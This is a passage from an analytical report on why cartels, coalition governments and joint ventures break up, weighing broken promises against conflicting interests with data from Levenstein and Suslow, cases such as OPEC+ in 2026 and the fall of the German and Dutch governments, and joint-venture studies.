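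Price wars are also ambiguous evidence of cheating. In a model that Edward Green and Robert Porter published in 1984, firms cannot see what their rivals produce. When the price drops, they can't tell whether a rival cheated or customers bought less. To deter cheating, they respond to any large drop with a temporary price war, then return to the high price. Nobody in the model cheats, and the price wars help the cartel survive. A historian who found the same pattern in price records might conclude that cheating had repeatedly broken up the cartel.

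### What ended the older cartels

Cartels last about five years on average, according to Levenstein and Suslow. Many break up within a year, but some survive for decades. Their survey brings together four samples of international cartels, two from Eckbo (1976) and one each from Griffin (1989) and Suslow (2005).

| Cause of breakdown | Eckbo, first sample | Eckbo, second sample | Griffin | Suslow |
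|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating and disagreement | 43.5% | 58.6% | 33.3% | 23.9% |
| Outside shock | 30.4% | – | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| New producers or substitute products | 26.1% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| Technological change | – | – | 9.3% | – |
| Antitrust indictment | – | – | – | 18.3% |
| Number of endings | 23 | 29 | 54 | 71 |

The percentages in Griffin's column add up to more than 100 because some cartels failed for several reasons. His figure for outside shocks is too high for this report's purposes because it includes some cartels that their members reorganised.

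The first row seems to support Stigler in Eckbo's samples and to contradict him in Suslow's. Much of the difference comes from the number of shocks. The Second World War alone ended more of Suslow's cartels than cheating and disagreement did. Excluding shocks and prosecutions, cheating and disagreement account for 17 of the remaining 28 endings in Suslow's sample, or 61 percent. The share is 63 percent in Eckbo's first sample and remains 59 percent in the second, which had no endings of either excluded kind.

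The first row combines the two causes we most need to separate. It includes both a cartel that collapses because a member secretly undercuts the agreed price and one that collapses because a member openly demands a larger quota and the rest refuse. An enforcer would have saved the first cartel, but the second had no agreed quota left to enforce.

Case studies of single industries can separate commitment problems from conflicting interests. Levenstein and Suslow examined studies of nineteen industries, several of which had more than one cartel at different times. New producers ended just over a third of these cartels, and bargaining problems ended about a quarter. War ended 15 percent, and legal action a little over 10 percent. Cheating ended only three cartels, less than 10 percent of the total. Many of the case studies reported that cheating was not a problem.

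These proportions allow a rough estimate for the older samples. If bargaining ended 25 percent of cartels and cheating at most 10 percent, cheating caused at most two-sevenths of the failures in the combined category. Applying that ratio to the first row of the table attributes between 7 and 17 percent of all endings to cheating. The estimate assumes that the older samples had the same mix as the case studies, and that mix depends on three cartels. Even so, the estimate is far below what one would expect from Stigler's argument.

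Some of the endings listed in the other rows may also have involved broken promises. The American firm Dow Chemical had agreed to leave certain export markets for bromine to German producers. When a world war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow for breaking the agreement, and Dow moved into their markets. A table of causes would list this ending under war, but it belongs in the broad count because an enforcer could have kept Dow out. It probably does not belong in the narrow count, because while the Germans could not export, Dow had little to gain from an agreement that both sides kept.

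Entry by new producers, the largest category in the case studies, is harder to blame on a lack of enforcement. A high price attracts outsiders who have promised nothing, so enforcing the members' promises would not stop them. The members can invite a newcomer to join, but then they have to agree on its share. If these talks fail, Levenstein and Suslow classify the breakdown as a bargaining problem.

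Bargaining problems also arise without newcomers, because no agreement covers every future change in demand or costs. If a cartel of three firms sets quotas for a market of 300 tonnes and demand falls to 200, the firms will have to lower their quotas to maintain the price, and may disagree about who should cut most.

### Cartels that prosecutors caught

Secret cartels became easier to study once governments began prosecuting them more vigorously in the 1990s. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had found guilty of breaking competition law since 1990. The cartels had lasted 8.1 years on average, although none could rely on a court. (Cartels that the authorities never found may have been different.)

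Antitrust action ended almost 80 percent of the cartels. About a sixth broke up before the authorities stepped in, because of cheating or because outside producers had grown too large. Cheating was the main cause in only six cases, which is 8 percent of the 79 cartels with a known cause of breakup, though nearly half of those that ended without the authorities' intervention. Many of the other cartels survived for years with some cheating.

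Some of the antitrust cases began when a member betrayed the cartel, so not all of them should be treated as outside shocks. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has promised automatic amnesty to the first member that confesses before an investigation begins. Amnesty applications rose from about one a year under an earlier, vaguer policy to about two a month under the new one. The European Commission introduced its own programme in 1996.

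An amnesty programme puts cartel members in much the same position as the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms each expect to gain 10 from continuing to collude. If only one confesses, it gets amnesty and a payoff of 0, while the other loses 50. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and so expects to lose 25. A firm that thinks its partner will keep quiet with probability p expects 10p − 50(1 − p) from silence and −25(1 − p) from confessing. Silence is better only if p is more than about 0.71. Two firms that would both prefer to keep colluding may therefore both confess, because each fears that the other will.

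Levenstein and Suslow argue that in such cases the authorities become "the instrument of the defecting firm". Antitrust action ended about 64 of the 81 cartels. In 29 of these, the investigation did not begin with an amnesty application, a customer's complaint or an earlier case. Another 13 came to light when firms already under investigation for one cartel offered evidence about another. That leaves about 22 that amnesty applications could have ended, though customers' complaints may have prompted some of those investigations.

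If all 22 were betrayals by a member, they and the six cases of cheating make up 35 percent of the endings with a known cause. Adding the 13 follow-on cases raises the share to 52 percent. The broad count for these cartels could range from 8 to 52 percent, depending on whether a confession counts as a broken promise. It should count, because a secret cartel cannot work unless its members keep quiet, and an enforcer hired by the cartel would have punished anyone who talked. The follow-on cases are more doubtful, because those firms confessed under the threat of heavier penalties.

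The narrow count is lower because firms often confessed after a cartel had stopped being worth much to them. The French company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to cartels in the animal feed additive methionine and the chemical methylglucamine. While under investigation for a vitamin cartel, it told the authorities about the methionine cartel but not the methylglucamine one. By then the methionine cartel had little effect on prices because a large rival, Monsanto, had refused to join, while the methylglucamine cartel's two members controlled the whole world market.

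| Cartel | What happened | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium phosphide | One producer charged far less than the agreed price, and the cartel collapsed after eleven months | Yes | Probably |
| Methionine | Monsanto stayed outside, and a member later confessed | Yes | No |
| Candle and paraffin wax | A meeting failed to agree on prices, and Shell applied for leniency the next month | Yes | Unclear |
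| Laminated tubes | A member confessed because it wanted to enter the American market, which the cartel had closed to it | Yes | No |
| Vitamin B6 | China's share of the world market grew from 3 to 48 percent in two years, and the members gave up | No | No |

Better enforcement might have kept the methionine cartel together on paper, but it would not have made the cartel profitable.

### Compensation and retaliation

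Levenstein and Suslow also used the 81 cartels to estimate how different methods of enforcement, used where courts were unavailable, affected the risk of what they call natural death. This includes collapse from cheating, disagreement, the growth of firms outside the cartel, or a member's decision to go to the authorities.

A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members who sold less than their share. Usually, a firm that had exceeded its quota had to buy the excess amount from a firm that had fallen short. Suppose the cartel price is 100 a tonne and a tonne costs 60 to make. A member that sells 10 tonnes over its quota gains an extra 400. If it must then buy 10 tonnes from a partner at 100 and sell them in place of its own output, it loses that 400 to the partner and gains nothing from cheating. The cartel also does not have to find out whether the firm cheated or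 was lucky with its customers, since the remedy is the same.

Cartels with such a scheme were significantly less likely to die a natural death, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats, for example by cutting prices or withholding supplies, were significantly more likely to do so. Only 19 percent of cartels retaliated, though nearly all relied on the threat of retaliation.

Retaliation may be a symptom of trouble that would have ended the cartel anyway, since firms seldom start price wars when everything is going well. Similarly, members who can agree on a compensation scheme may trust each other more to begin with. The evidence therefore does not prove that retaliation destroys cartels, but it does count against the idea that cartels survive mainly by fighting occasional price wars.

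Retaliation could also follow a disagreement over terms. When Løgstør, a member of a European cartel in insulated heating pipes, refused the terms that the industry leader ABB proposed, prices fell by 20 percent in the main markets. ABB wanted to force Løgstør to accept a deal. The cartel survived, although for a while its members met only in groups of two or three.

Penalties that members agree on beforehand seem to work better than retaliation. In Suslow's study of older cartels, those with self-imposed penalties lasted longer. American sugar refiners used the Sugar Institute as a kind of court, where a firm accused of cheating could prove its innocence. When a violation was real, the other refiners usually ignored it or matched it.

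Trade associations helped members communicate and settle disputes. The cartels that used them were less likely to break down on their own, but the authorities were more likely to catch them, partly because associations keep written records.

A cartel was more likely to break up if a member earned too little to cover its interest payments. This fits the theory that collusion requires patience, since firms short of money value the future less. Such a firm would probably still prefer a cartel that everyone respected to open competition, so its cheating belongs in both counts. Market interest rates had no measurable effect, perhaps because members of healthy cartels were already well above the minimum patience that collusion requires.

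The number of members made no difference either, although the condition implies that collusion is harder with more firms. Levenstein and Suslow report that every comparable study of cartel duration has found the same. Large cartels may survive because many have a trade association to organise them. Industries where collusion was hardest may also have produced few cartels to study.

### Cartels with the law on their side

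If a lack of enforcement were the main obstacle, cartels should do much better when the law supports them. The United States tried something close to this during the Depression, when the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries write "codes of fair competition" that were in effect exempt from antitrust law. Industries had written about 700 codes by 1935, when the Supreme Court struck the act down.

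Levenstein and Suslow describe opposite results in two of these industries. In steel, the economist Jonathan Baker found that the code made cooperation the best choice for each producer whatever the others did. When demand fell unexpectedly, the firms no longer suspected each other of cheating. They continued to cooperate after the code ended, apparently because they had learned how. Pasta makers could not collude even with a code. Large firms with low costs wanted a very different price from small firms with high costs, so there was no agreement to enforce.

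Nineteenth-century American railroads, which repeatedly tried and failed to fix their rates, are a better case for Stigler. Paul MacAvoy argued in 1965 that they failed because they could not prevent cheating, though later work disputes this. The Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, could then use state power to enforce rates, which the railroads' voluntary agreements could not do. If MacAvoy was right, these failures belong in both counts.

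Some state governments supported the cartels that American salt producers formed in the nineteenth century, but each cartel collapsed within a year or two because new producers could easily enter the industry.

Swedish brewers needed better control over cartel members. After about a decade of largely unsuccessful negotiations, they formed a cartel in 1894 with better means of supervision. A successor founded in 1906 lasted fifty years. The historian Torbjörn Lundqvist attributes this success to lessons from the early failures and a stronger brewers' association.

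The closest thing to full enforcement is a joint sales agency, which sells the output of all the members. Members can't secretly undercut each other because they no longer set their own prices. Seven of the nineteen industries in the case studies had such an agency, and most of them were among the more successful. In a study of American export cartels, which the law allowed, Andrew Dick found that those with a single sales agent were less likely to fail. However, firms probably find it easier to set up an agency when they already agree on most things, so the agencies may not fully explain why these cartels did better.

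### Tin and coffee

Governments have also formed cartels of a kind by signing treaties to support the price of a commodity. The International Tin Council included both producing and consuming countries. It bought tin when the price was low, stored it in a buffer stock, and limited its producing members' exports.

In the early 1980s manufacturers were replacing tin cans with aluminium ones, and Brazil, which did not belong to the International Tin Council, was mining much more tin. Smugglers also evaded the export limits. The council kept buying tin with borrowed money until October 1985, when it announced that it could not pay its debts. The London Metal Exchange suspended trading in tin, and the price later fell by about half.

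Some cheating took place, but it does not seem to have decided the outcome. With Brazilian output growing and demand weak, even full compliance with the export limits would at best have delayed the collapse. The tin council's lenders did suffer from a lack of enforcement, because the member governments refused to cover its debts and the English courts ruled that they did not have to, but that dispute was between the council and outsiders. The coalition's own failure was mainly due to outside shocks, so it is not counted under either commitment problems or conflicting interests.

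Unlike most cartels, the International Coffee Agreement had help from its customers. Importing members, including the United States, required certificates showing that coffee had been exported within the exporting country's quota. Exporters could still sell their surplus cheaply to countries outside the agreement, which annoyed the importers who were paying the full price.

The members suspended the coffee export quotas in July 1989 because they could not agree on new ones. The United States and several Central American producers wanted a larger share for the milder coffees that consumers increasingly preferred. Brazil, which had the largest quota, would not give up enough of it. Prices fell sharply, which hurt Brazil as well as its rivals. The exporters failed mostly because they disagreed over terms. For the United States, the problem may have been closer to conflicting interests, because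 it had supported high coffee prices partly to help friendly governments during the Cold War, and this motive was fading.

The coffee agreement also belongs in neither count, because its members ended the quotas openly and under its own rules. Customs checks did not prevent this, because enforcement can do little once members disagree about what to enforce.

### OPEC+ in 2026

The best-known surviving cartel is OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, which sets oil production targets with Russia and other allies as OPEC+. No court can make a member respect its quota, though economists have discussed whether Saudi Arabia, the largest exporter, acts as an enforcer. Levenstein and Suslow left state-run cartels such as OPEC out of their sample because governments pursue political influence and economic stability as well as profit.

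The United Arab Emirates (UAE) left both groups on 1 May 2026, after 59 years in OPEC. The country said it wanted to prioritize expanding its production capacity, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. The war with Iran had begun two months earlier, but Atkinson's *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit* (2026) traces the departure to years of growing tension.

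MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) reports, using OPEC's figures, that the UAE produced 3.9 million barrels a day in September, 470,000 more than its quota would have allowed. At $90 a barrel, the extra oil would bring in about $42 million a day before costs. The UAE's state oil company disputes the data. One analyst thought leaving OPEC had clearly helped, while another gave most of the credit to the UAE's willingness to take risks in restarting exports during the war.

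The UAE's exit from OPEC counts as neither a commitment problem nor a clear conflict of interest. OPEC's rules allow a member to withdraw after giving notice, so an enforcer could at most have delayed the exit. It is less clear whether a higher quota would have kept the UAE in. If it would have, the cause was a disagreement over terms. If the UAE would have refused any limit that the others could accept, the cause was a conflict of interest.

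A commitment problem may also have played a part. Oil capacity takes years and a lot of money to build, and a country that invests in it needs to know that its partners will raise its quota when the work is finished. By then, they will have a strong incentive to refuse. If the UAE feared this, a binding promise of future quotas might have kept it in OPEC, even though nobody had broken a promise.

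Iraq is now making a similar complaint about OPEC+'s first review of how much each member can produce, which the group planned to use to help set targets for 2027. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that the review put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq considers too low. Kazakhstan has made the same objection to its own figure. On 29 November, the group postponed the decision until June 2027, unless market conditions allow an earlier one.

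The next day, Gulf Times' *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (2026) reported that, after a clash with Saudi Arabia, Iraq might suspend its membership or leave. EconoTimes' *Iraq Rules Out OPEC Exit While Seeking 5.9 Million-Barrel-a-Day Quota* (2026) reported that the Iraqi oil ministry denied this on 1 December but still wanted the higher quota. In *Opec is not breaking up, says Saudi energy minister*, Rahman (2026) reports that the Saudi minister saw "merit" in the group's working together.

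The war has left most of the Gulf members of OPEC+ unable to produce even what their quotas allow, which is partly why cheating is not the immediate problem. MarineLink reports that all of the region's remaining OPEC+ members except Oman pumped less than their quotas in September. The temptation to cheat may return when exports recover. For now, the members disagree about shares, and private information makes the disagreement worse. When quotas depend on capacity, each country has reason to exaggerate how much it can produce. OPEC+ hired outside consultants to address this, but Iraq does not accept their findings. Even an enforcer that could hold Iraq to an agreed quota could not settle how much oil Iraq can pump.

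## Why do coalition governments end early?

Coalition governments leave a better record of their disputes than cartels do. Parties publish their aims in manifestos before an election. Those that govern together often sign an agreement on what the government will do, although no court enforces it. When the government falls, journalists and political scientists record the reason. We can therefore compare what each party wanted, what it promised and why it left.

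### The recorded reasons

Between 2008 and 2021, 53 governments in ten Central and Eastern European countries ended early by political choice, while 30 lasted until a regular election. Country experts gave these reasons for the early endings.

| Reason | Governments | Share of early endings |
|---|---|---|
| Policy conflict between partners | 16 | 30% |
| Defeat by the opposition in parliament | 12 | 23% |
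| Early election | 8 | 15% |
| Conflict over personnel | 7 | 13% |
| Conflict within a party | 5 | 9% |
| A new party joined | 1 | 2% |

The rows do not add up to 53 because some governments ended for more than one of these reasons and others for none of them. Western Europe has a similar pattern, except that about a quarter of its governments end in an early election.

Policy and personnel conflicts account for at most 23 of the 53 early endings, or 43 percent. This is a rough ceiling for the broad count, because a party that has broken a promise to its partners will usually be in open conflict with them. Some defeats in parliament may also begin when a partner deserts the government, and including all 12 defeats would raise the ceiling to 66 percent. The true figure is probably well below both percentages, since partners often quarrel without anyone breaking a promise.

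*Serious Conflicts with Benign Outcomes?* (So 2023) uses the Party Government in Europe Database to study 15 Western European countries from 1950 to 2019. Its appendix counts parties instead of governments, with one entry for each party in each parliamentary term. Of the 498 entries for parties in coalitions, 254 (51 percent) involved a government that ended in conflict. The database lists the party itself as responsible in 179 of these. In 138 of the 179 (77 percent), the conflict was purely a policy dispute between partners.

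Counting responsible parties instead of endings exaggerates the share of policy disputes between partners, because each of these disputes has at least two responsible parties. If each had exactly two and every other conflict had one, the 138 entries for these disputes would represent 69 endings and the other 41 entries would represent 41. Policy disputes between partners would then account for 63 percent of the endings caused by conflict.

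A coalition can end over policy without a conflict of interest in the strict sense or a broken promise. Norway's centre-right coalition of 1989 had what Norwegians call a "suicide paragraph" in its agreement. The partners disagreed about European integration and agreed to dissolve the government if the issue became pressing. A year later Norway began negotiating over the European Economic Area, and the Centre Party left. This is an ending over policy in So's classification, but it counts as neither a conflict of interest nor a commitment problem, because an enforcer would have upheld the partners' agreement to part.

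A broken promise can cause what looks like a personal quarrel. Ireland's Labour Party left its coalition with Fianna Fáil in November 1994 after the prime minister, Albert Reynolds, appointed a senior judge at a cabinet meeting that Labour's ministers did not attend. If the partners had agreed to make such appointments jointly, and both still wanted the coalition on those terms, the case would count as both a personal quarrel and a commitment problem.

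Party leaders also have a motive to present their quarrels as matters of principle. In a study by So, junior partners gained about 3.6 percentage points at the next election after a policy break-up they were responsible for. Prime ministers' parties lost 5.8 points after other kinds of conflict, though that category has only 16 entries for coalition parties. The records may therefore overstate how often policy was the real cause.

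It is also hard to decide when a coalition has ended. In *Termination of Danish Government Coalitions*, a study of Denmark from 1945 to 1993, Damgaard (1994) showed that the findings depend heavily on how one defines a government. Many datasets record a new government whenever the prime minister changes, even if the same parties continue to govern together, so a count of fallen governments can include coalitions that survived.

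### When leaving is worth more than staying

*Coalition Termination and the Strategic Timing of Parliamentary Elections* (Lupia and Strøm, 1995) models a government's fall as the result of a choice party leaders make after an event such as a scandal or a recession, rather than of the event alone. Leaders can stay in the coalition, look for other partners or call an election. The value of each option depends on the rules of parliament and on how leaders expect people to vote.

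Suppose the rest of the term is worth 10 to parties A and B together, with 6 going to A and 4 to B. A scandal then damages A, and an immediate election would now be worth 3 to A and 5 to B, after campaign costs. B would prefer the election to its current share. But if A offers B 6 and keeps 4, both do better than they would in an election, so the coalition continues on new terms.

Now suppose the scandal hurts the opposition instead, so that an election is worth 5 to A and 6 to B. The two parties would need a total of 11 to stay, but the government is worth only 10. No division satisfies both, so they call an election. The coalition can also end without an election. Suppose an election is worth 3 to A, and a third party offers B a share worth 8 in a new government. Matching that offer would leave A with only 2, which is less than it would get from an election.

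These examples fit two of Lupia and Strøm's conclusions: outside shocks do not automatically end coalitions, and a party with good prospects at the polls does not always force an election. It may do better by threatening one to get concessions.

However, the partners need some trust to renegotiate. A's concession to B may be a law that takes a year to pass, and A may drop it if its poll ratings recover. If B foresees this, it will leave, even though both would have preferred the new deal. Someone who could enforce the new deal would save this coalition. Neither count includes this case, because A and B never signed the new deal, so nobody broke it.

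Coalition partners who care about several issues may have more ways to compensate each other. A party that gives way on taxes can ask for something on housing, whereas partners who care about a single issue have little else to trade. This is a conjecture. *Working through the issues* (2016) noted that little research had explored how the importance parties attach to different issues affects coalition stability.

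Under the model, early elections should become more likely as the next scheduled election approaches, because the parties give up less time in office by calling one. The risk that a new coalition replaces the old one without an election should stay level or fall, because the new coalition would have little time to govern. *Cabinet Terminations and Critical Events* tested these predictions on data from 15 countries and found qualified support.

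Parties do not seem to benefit much from leaving a coalition. *Dissolvers, disputers, and defectors* (2011) examined Western European parties that had left a coalition, dissolved parliament or taken part in a dispute that ended a government, and found that they generally ended up no better off, and usually worse off. They may have miscalculated, or they may have left when things were already going badly, in which case staying might have been even worse.

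So's finding that junior partners gain votes is consistent with this, because parties want more than votes. *Coalition dynamics* (Müller, Bäck and Hellström 2023) reviews research by Margit Tavits showing that parties tend to exclude former defectors from later coalitions. A party that walks out can therefore gain votes but lose its chance of governing. The threat of exclusion helps enforce coalition agreements without a court, and may deter some break-ups.

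### Do written agreements help?

Coalition partners face a commitment problem partly because each minister runs a separate department. Suppose party A controls the health ministry and party B controls the finance ministry. B promises money for hospitals if A votes for its tax cut. Once the tax cut has passed, B has less reason to provide the money.

The political scientists Michael Laver and Kenneth Shepsle argued that coalitions can avoid commitment problems by letting each party decide policy in its own departments, so that nobody has to trust a minister to carry out another party's wishes. Many coalitions negotiate joint policies, however, and the parties in them have ways of checking on each other. A party may place a junior minister in a department that its partner runs, chair the parliamentary committee that examines the department's bills, or question the partner's ministers in parliament.

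Müller and colleagues describe much research on when parties use these devices, but the evidence on what the devices achieve is mostly indirect. Some of it concerns parliamentary rules. Governments that can make the last amendment to a bill are less likely to collapse early, perhaps because they can reverse changes that violate the coalition's deal. Early collapse is more likely where the prime minister alone can dissolve parliament, as one would expect if that power makes it easier to call an election when the polls are good.

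More direct tests of written agreements have had mixed results. Krauss, in *Stability Through Control?*, set out to compare about 400 coalition governments in 25 European countries between 1945 and 2015, using the length of an agreement as a sign of how much it covers. The published study found that agreements make governments more stable, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *New article by Svenja Krauss published by West European Politics*. But Müller and colleagues report that Erik Damgaard, in a 2008 study of how governments end, found that written agreements mattered little for keeping them in office. A strong mutual commitment to coalition discipline, meaning that the parties expect their members to vote together, did help governments avoid ending in conflict.

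These comparisons are difficult because coalitions that expect trouble put more in writing. Wolfgang Müller and Kaare Strøm found that coalition agreements were more likely when the partners' aims differed more and when they had more reason to fear opportunism. *Coalition Agreements as Control Devices* (Klüver, Bäck and Krauss 2023) argues that parties negotiate over an issue only if they disagree about it and it matters to all of them.

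Comparing coalitions that have long agreements with those that have short ones can make a useful agreement look harmful. Suppose 100 friendly coalitions sign short agreements, and 30 end early. A further 100 coalitions, whose partners distrust each other, sign long agreements, and 45 end early instead of 60. The long agreements have prevented a quarter of the failures in their group, yet coalitions with long agreements still fail one and a half times as often as the others. The comparison can also make long agreements look more useful than they are, because partners who manage to settle a hundred disputes on paper may simply get on better than partners who give up after ten.

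Even a reliable estimate would not isolate the effect of commitment. Krauss argues that a coalition agreement settles divisive questions before the parties take office, or provides a procedure for settling them later. Either would reduce disagreement over terms, whether or not the agreement made anyone's promises more credible. *Let's Just Agree to Disagree* (Bowler, Bräuninger and colleagues, 2016) describes a trade-off between these two approaches. Parties can negotiate a detailed policy deal, which leaves less to argue about later, or agree on a dispute procedure and postpone the argument.

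Coalition agreements seem to help governments act. Müller and colleagues cite a study of economic reforms in 11 Western European countries from 1978 to 2017. Coalitions with written agreements passed more reforms if they had a majority and no more parties than they needed for it. Agreements also made ideological conflict less of an obstacle to reform. The agreements are unenforceable, but parties may keep them because breaking a published promise is embarrassing.

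### Germany, November 2024

The German government that took office in December 2021 combined the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Free Democrats (FDP), a small pro-business party. The Social Democrats and Greens wanted more public investment, while the FDP opposed higher taxes and more borrowing. The partners reconciled these aims partly by moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing rights into a climate fund. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled the transfer illegal.

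A year later the parties could not agree on a budget for 2025. Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, wanted to suspend the constitutional limit on borrowing because of the war in Ukraine. His finance minister, the FDP leader Christian Lindner, had already called for tax cuts and a weaker climate policy, and he refused. Scholz dismissed Lindner on 6 November, and the FDP left the government.

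An enforcer would have had trouble saving this coalition. The partners had promised to respect the borrowing limit, but the constitution allows parliament to suspend it in an emergency, so Scholz's proposal did not clearly break their agreement. An enforcer also could not have replaced the €60 billion that had made the agreement affordable. The court's ruling was an outside shock that left the partners with less to share. Either they then failed to agree on a new division, or no division remained that all three would accept.

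There is also some evidence that the FDP planned its desertion. Leading members had prepared for a break-up weeks in advance, and a party document discussed the best date and how to present it to the public. If the coalition agreement was a promise to govern together until the election due in 2025, the broad count could include this case. The narrow count probably would not, because the FDP's leaders seem to have concluded that even a coalition that kept to its agreement would ruin them at the polls. In the February 2025 election, the party won 4.3 percent of the vote and lost all its seats. This does not prove that leaving was a mistake, since the party had been polling near or below the 5 percent threshold for months.

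### The Netherlands, June 2025

The Dutch coalition of 2024 brought together four right-wing and centrist parties under an independent prime minister, Dick Schoof. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom (PVV), the largest of the four, wanted drastic limits on asylum. The coalition agreement allowed the government to use emergency powers to suspend parts of the asylum law if it could justify doing so. New Social Contract, one of the partners, found the justification inadequate. In October 2024 the parties settled for ordinary legislation instead.

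In May 2025 Wilders presented ten further demands, including using the army to guard the borders and turning away all asylum seekers. The other parties rejected them and pointed out that the PVV's own asylum minister was free to bring proposals to the cabinet. Wilders withdrew his party on 3 June, and the government fell after eleven months.

Wilders's demands went beyond the coalition agreement, so an enforcer could not have made his partners accept them. If the agreement bound the PVV to serve a full term, an enforcer could have kept the party in the government, and the broad count includes the case. The narrow count includes it if Wilders would have stayed for the original programme but no longer believed that his partners would deliver it, because the coalition then had a commitment problem. The dispute over emergency powers gave him some reason to doubt them.

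The new demands suggest that the original programme was no longer enough for Wilders. It was still moving forward, since the lower house passed two of the government's asylum bills in July, a month after he left. On this evidence, the coalition more likely ended because of a conflict of interest, or a failed bid for better terms, than because of a commitment problem. The PVV lost 11 of its 37 seats in the October election, and its former partner, the liberal VVD, had already ruled out governing with it again.

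## Why do business alliances and joint ventures fail when courts can enforce their contracts?

Unlike members of a price-fixing cartel, companies in a lawful partnership can sue a partner that breaks the contract. Lawful partnerships are therefore a rough control group. If weak enforcement caused most coalition failures, these partnerships should rarely fail, and the failures that do occur should mostly have other causes.

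The comparison is only partial, because a court is a much weaker enforcer than the one in the enforcement test. Going to court costs money and usually leads to compensation rather than renewed cooperation. Business partners also rely on many promises that are too vague for a judge to tell whether they were kept.

The evidence covers joint ventures and alliances, which overlap. A joint venture is a business that two or more firms own together. An alliance is any lasting agreement between firms to cooperate, whether or not they own a business together.

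### Why estimates of failure vary so much

Management writers often put the failure rate of joint ventures and alliances between 40 and 70 percent. The range is wide partly because some count only ventures that closed, some count every venture that changed owners, and others count those that disappointed their owners.

Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal (2006), in *Direct Competition, Number of Partners and the Longevity of Stakes*, surveyed Spanish firms about joint ventures that the business press had reported between 1986 and 1992. By February 2002 the firms had left 54 of the 82 ventures in the sample.

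| The firm's position in February 2002 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The venture had dissolved | 24 | 29% |
| The firm had sold its stake | 25 | 30% |
| The firm had bought all the other shares | 5 | 6% |
| The firm was still in the venture | 28 | 34% |

The failure rate in this sample is 29 percent if only dissolutions count as failures and 66 percent if all exits do. Both figures may be inaccurate, because the firms returned only 99 of the 609 questionnaires, and managers may have been less willing to report on a venture that went badly.

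The share of ventures that have ended also depends on the length of the study. If 8 percent of the surviving ventures end each year, 22 percent of the original group will have ended after three years and 57 percent after ten.

How long a venture lasts is also a poor guide to how satisfied its owners are. In 1991 the management researchers Geringer and Hebert compared ventures' survival, duration and stability with the partners' satisfaction and the ventures' performance, and found correlations from 0.29 to 0.60. Even at 0.60, one measure accounts for only 36 percent of the variation in the other.

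Makino, Chan and colleagues (2007), in *Intended and unintended termination of international joint ventures*, classified about 10 percent of terminations as intended, meaning that the venture had achieved its original purpose. The other 90 percent followed an unforeseen change outside the venture, within it or between the partners. Broken promises mostly fall into the last of these groups, so commitment problems probably caused well under 90 percent of terminations.

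### When one partner buys the other out

Bruce Kogut, a management professor, studied 92 manufacturing ventures in the United States. In Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, he explains that dissolution can mean that the business failed or that the partners had a fundamental conflict, whereas an acquisition suggests only that one partner, or an outsider, values the venture more than its current owners do.

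Suppose two firms, A and B, each own half of a venture worth 100. Demand then grows, and the venture would be worth 140 to A if A could run it together with its own factories. If A buys B's half for 70, both firms are better off by 20. The coalition has ended, but neither firm would want a court to block the sale.

Kogut's *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* (1991) treats a joint venture as a financial option, a limited investment now that lets a firm expand later if the market develops well. The data on the 92 ventures fit this view, since unexpected market growth made an acquisition more likely. This suggests that the acquisitions were not mostly failures, which one would expect to follow bad news.

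Some partners even plan the buyout at the start. When the engineering group Asea Brown Boveri (ABB) formed a power-generation venture with Westinghouse, the contract gave ABB the right to buy the venture and Westinghouse the right to sell. Kogut thought Westinghouse was likely using the venture to leave the industry gradually. A study that counted such a buyout as a failure would misclassify a contract that worked as planned.

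Buyouts are common enough to affect the overall figures. *The Effect of National Culture on Partner Buyouts in Cross-Border Biotechnology Alliances* (Folta and Ferrier, 1999) reports Seung Ho Park and Michael Russo's finding that 16.2 percent of electronics ventures were bought out within three years of forming.

### Rivalry and difficult management

In *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (1996), Park and Russo also studied why electronics ventures fail, counting failures separately from acquisitions by a partner. Their main finding was that a venture was significantly less likely to survive if its partners competed with each other outside it. The risk of failure peaked in the middle of a venture's life.

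Rivalry between partners could shorten ventures through either commitment problems or conflicting interests. A firm that learns its partner's production methods can gain more from them if the two sell to the same customers, so rivals have more reason to break a promise not to copy. Rivals are also more likely to want incompatible things. For example, one may want the venture to expand into a market that the other already serves. An enforcer could stop the copying but could not make both firms want the expansion. A higher failure rate among rivals is therefore consistent with both explanations.

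Ventures may fail because they are hard to run rather than because the partners are rivals. Beamish and Lupton (2009) point out in *Managing Joint Ventures* that parent companies may differ in management style as well as in their goals. If such differences cause failures, partners from different countries should have more trouble. In *The effect of national culture, organizational complementarity, and economic motivation*, Park and Ungson (1997) tested this on 186 ventures and found that cultural distance had no general effect on dissolution. Ventures between American and Japanese firms lasted longer than those between two American firms, though this may be because companies choose foreign partners more carefully.

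Folta and Ferrier also report some evidence from the same study that cultural distance made buyouts more likely. A researcher who treated all endings alike could therefore conclude that cultural differences destroy ventures, when they may only affect who ends up owning them.

Besides culture, a firm's senior managers can be a source of difficulty. *The role of frictions due to top management* (2022) examines 235 alliances started by the fifty largest pharmaceutical firms. It argues that senior managers can act on news about an alliance only once it reaches them, and that the make-up of the top team affects how well they judge it. The results broadly support this. A firm may therefore end a sound alliance or keep a poor one because of what its managers notice, and no contract with the partner would change that.

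Rivalry isn't always harmful, either. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal argue that adding partners usually makes a venture more fragile, because there are more interests to reconcile and more chances to leave the work to others. But when all the partners are competitors, a larger group can reach a scale that no member could reach alone, which gives each a reason to stay. Their results suggest that the effect of adding partners depends on whether the partners compete, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed.

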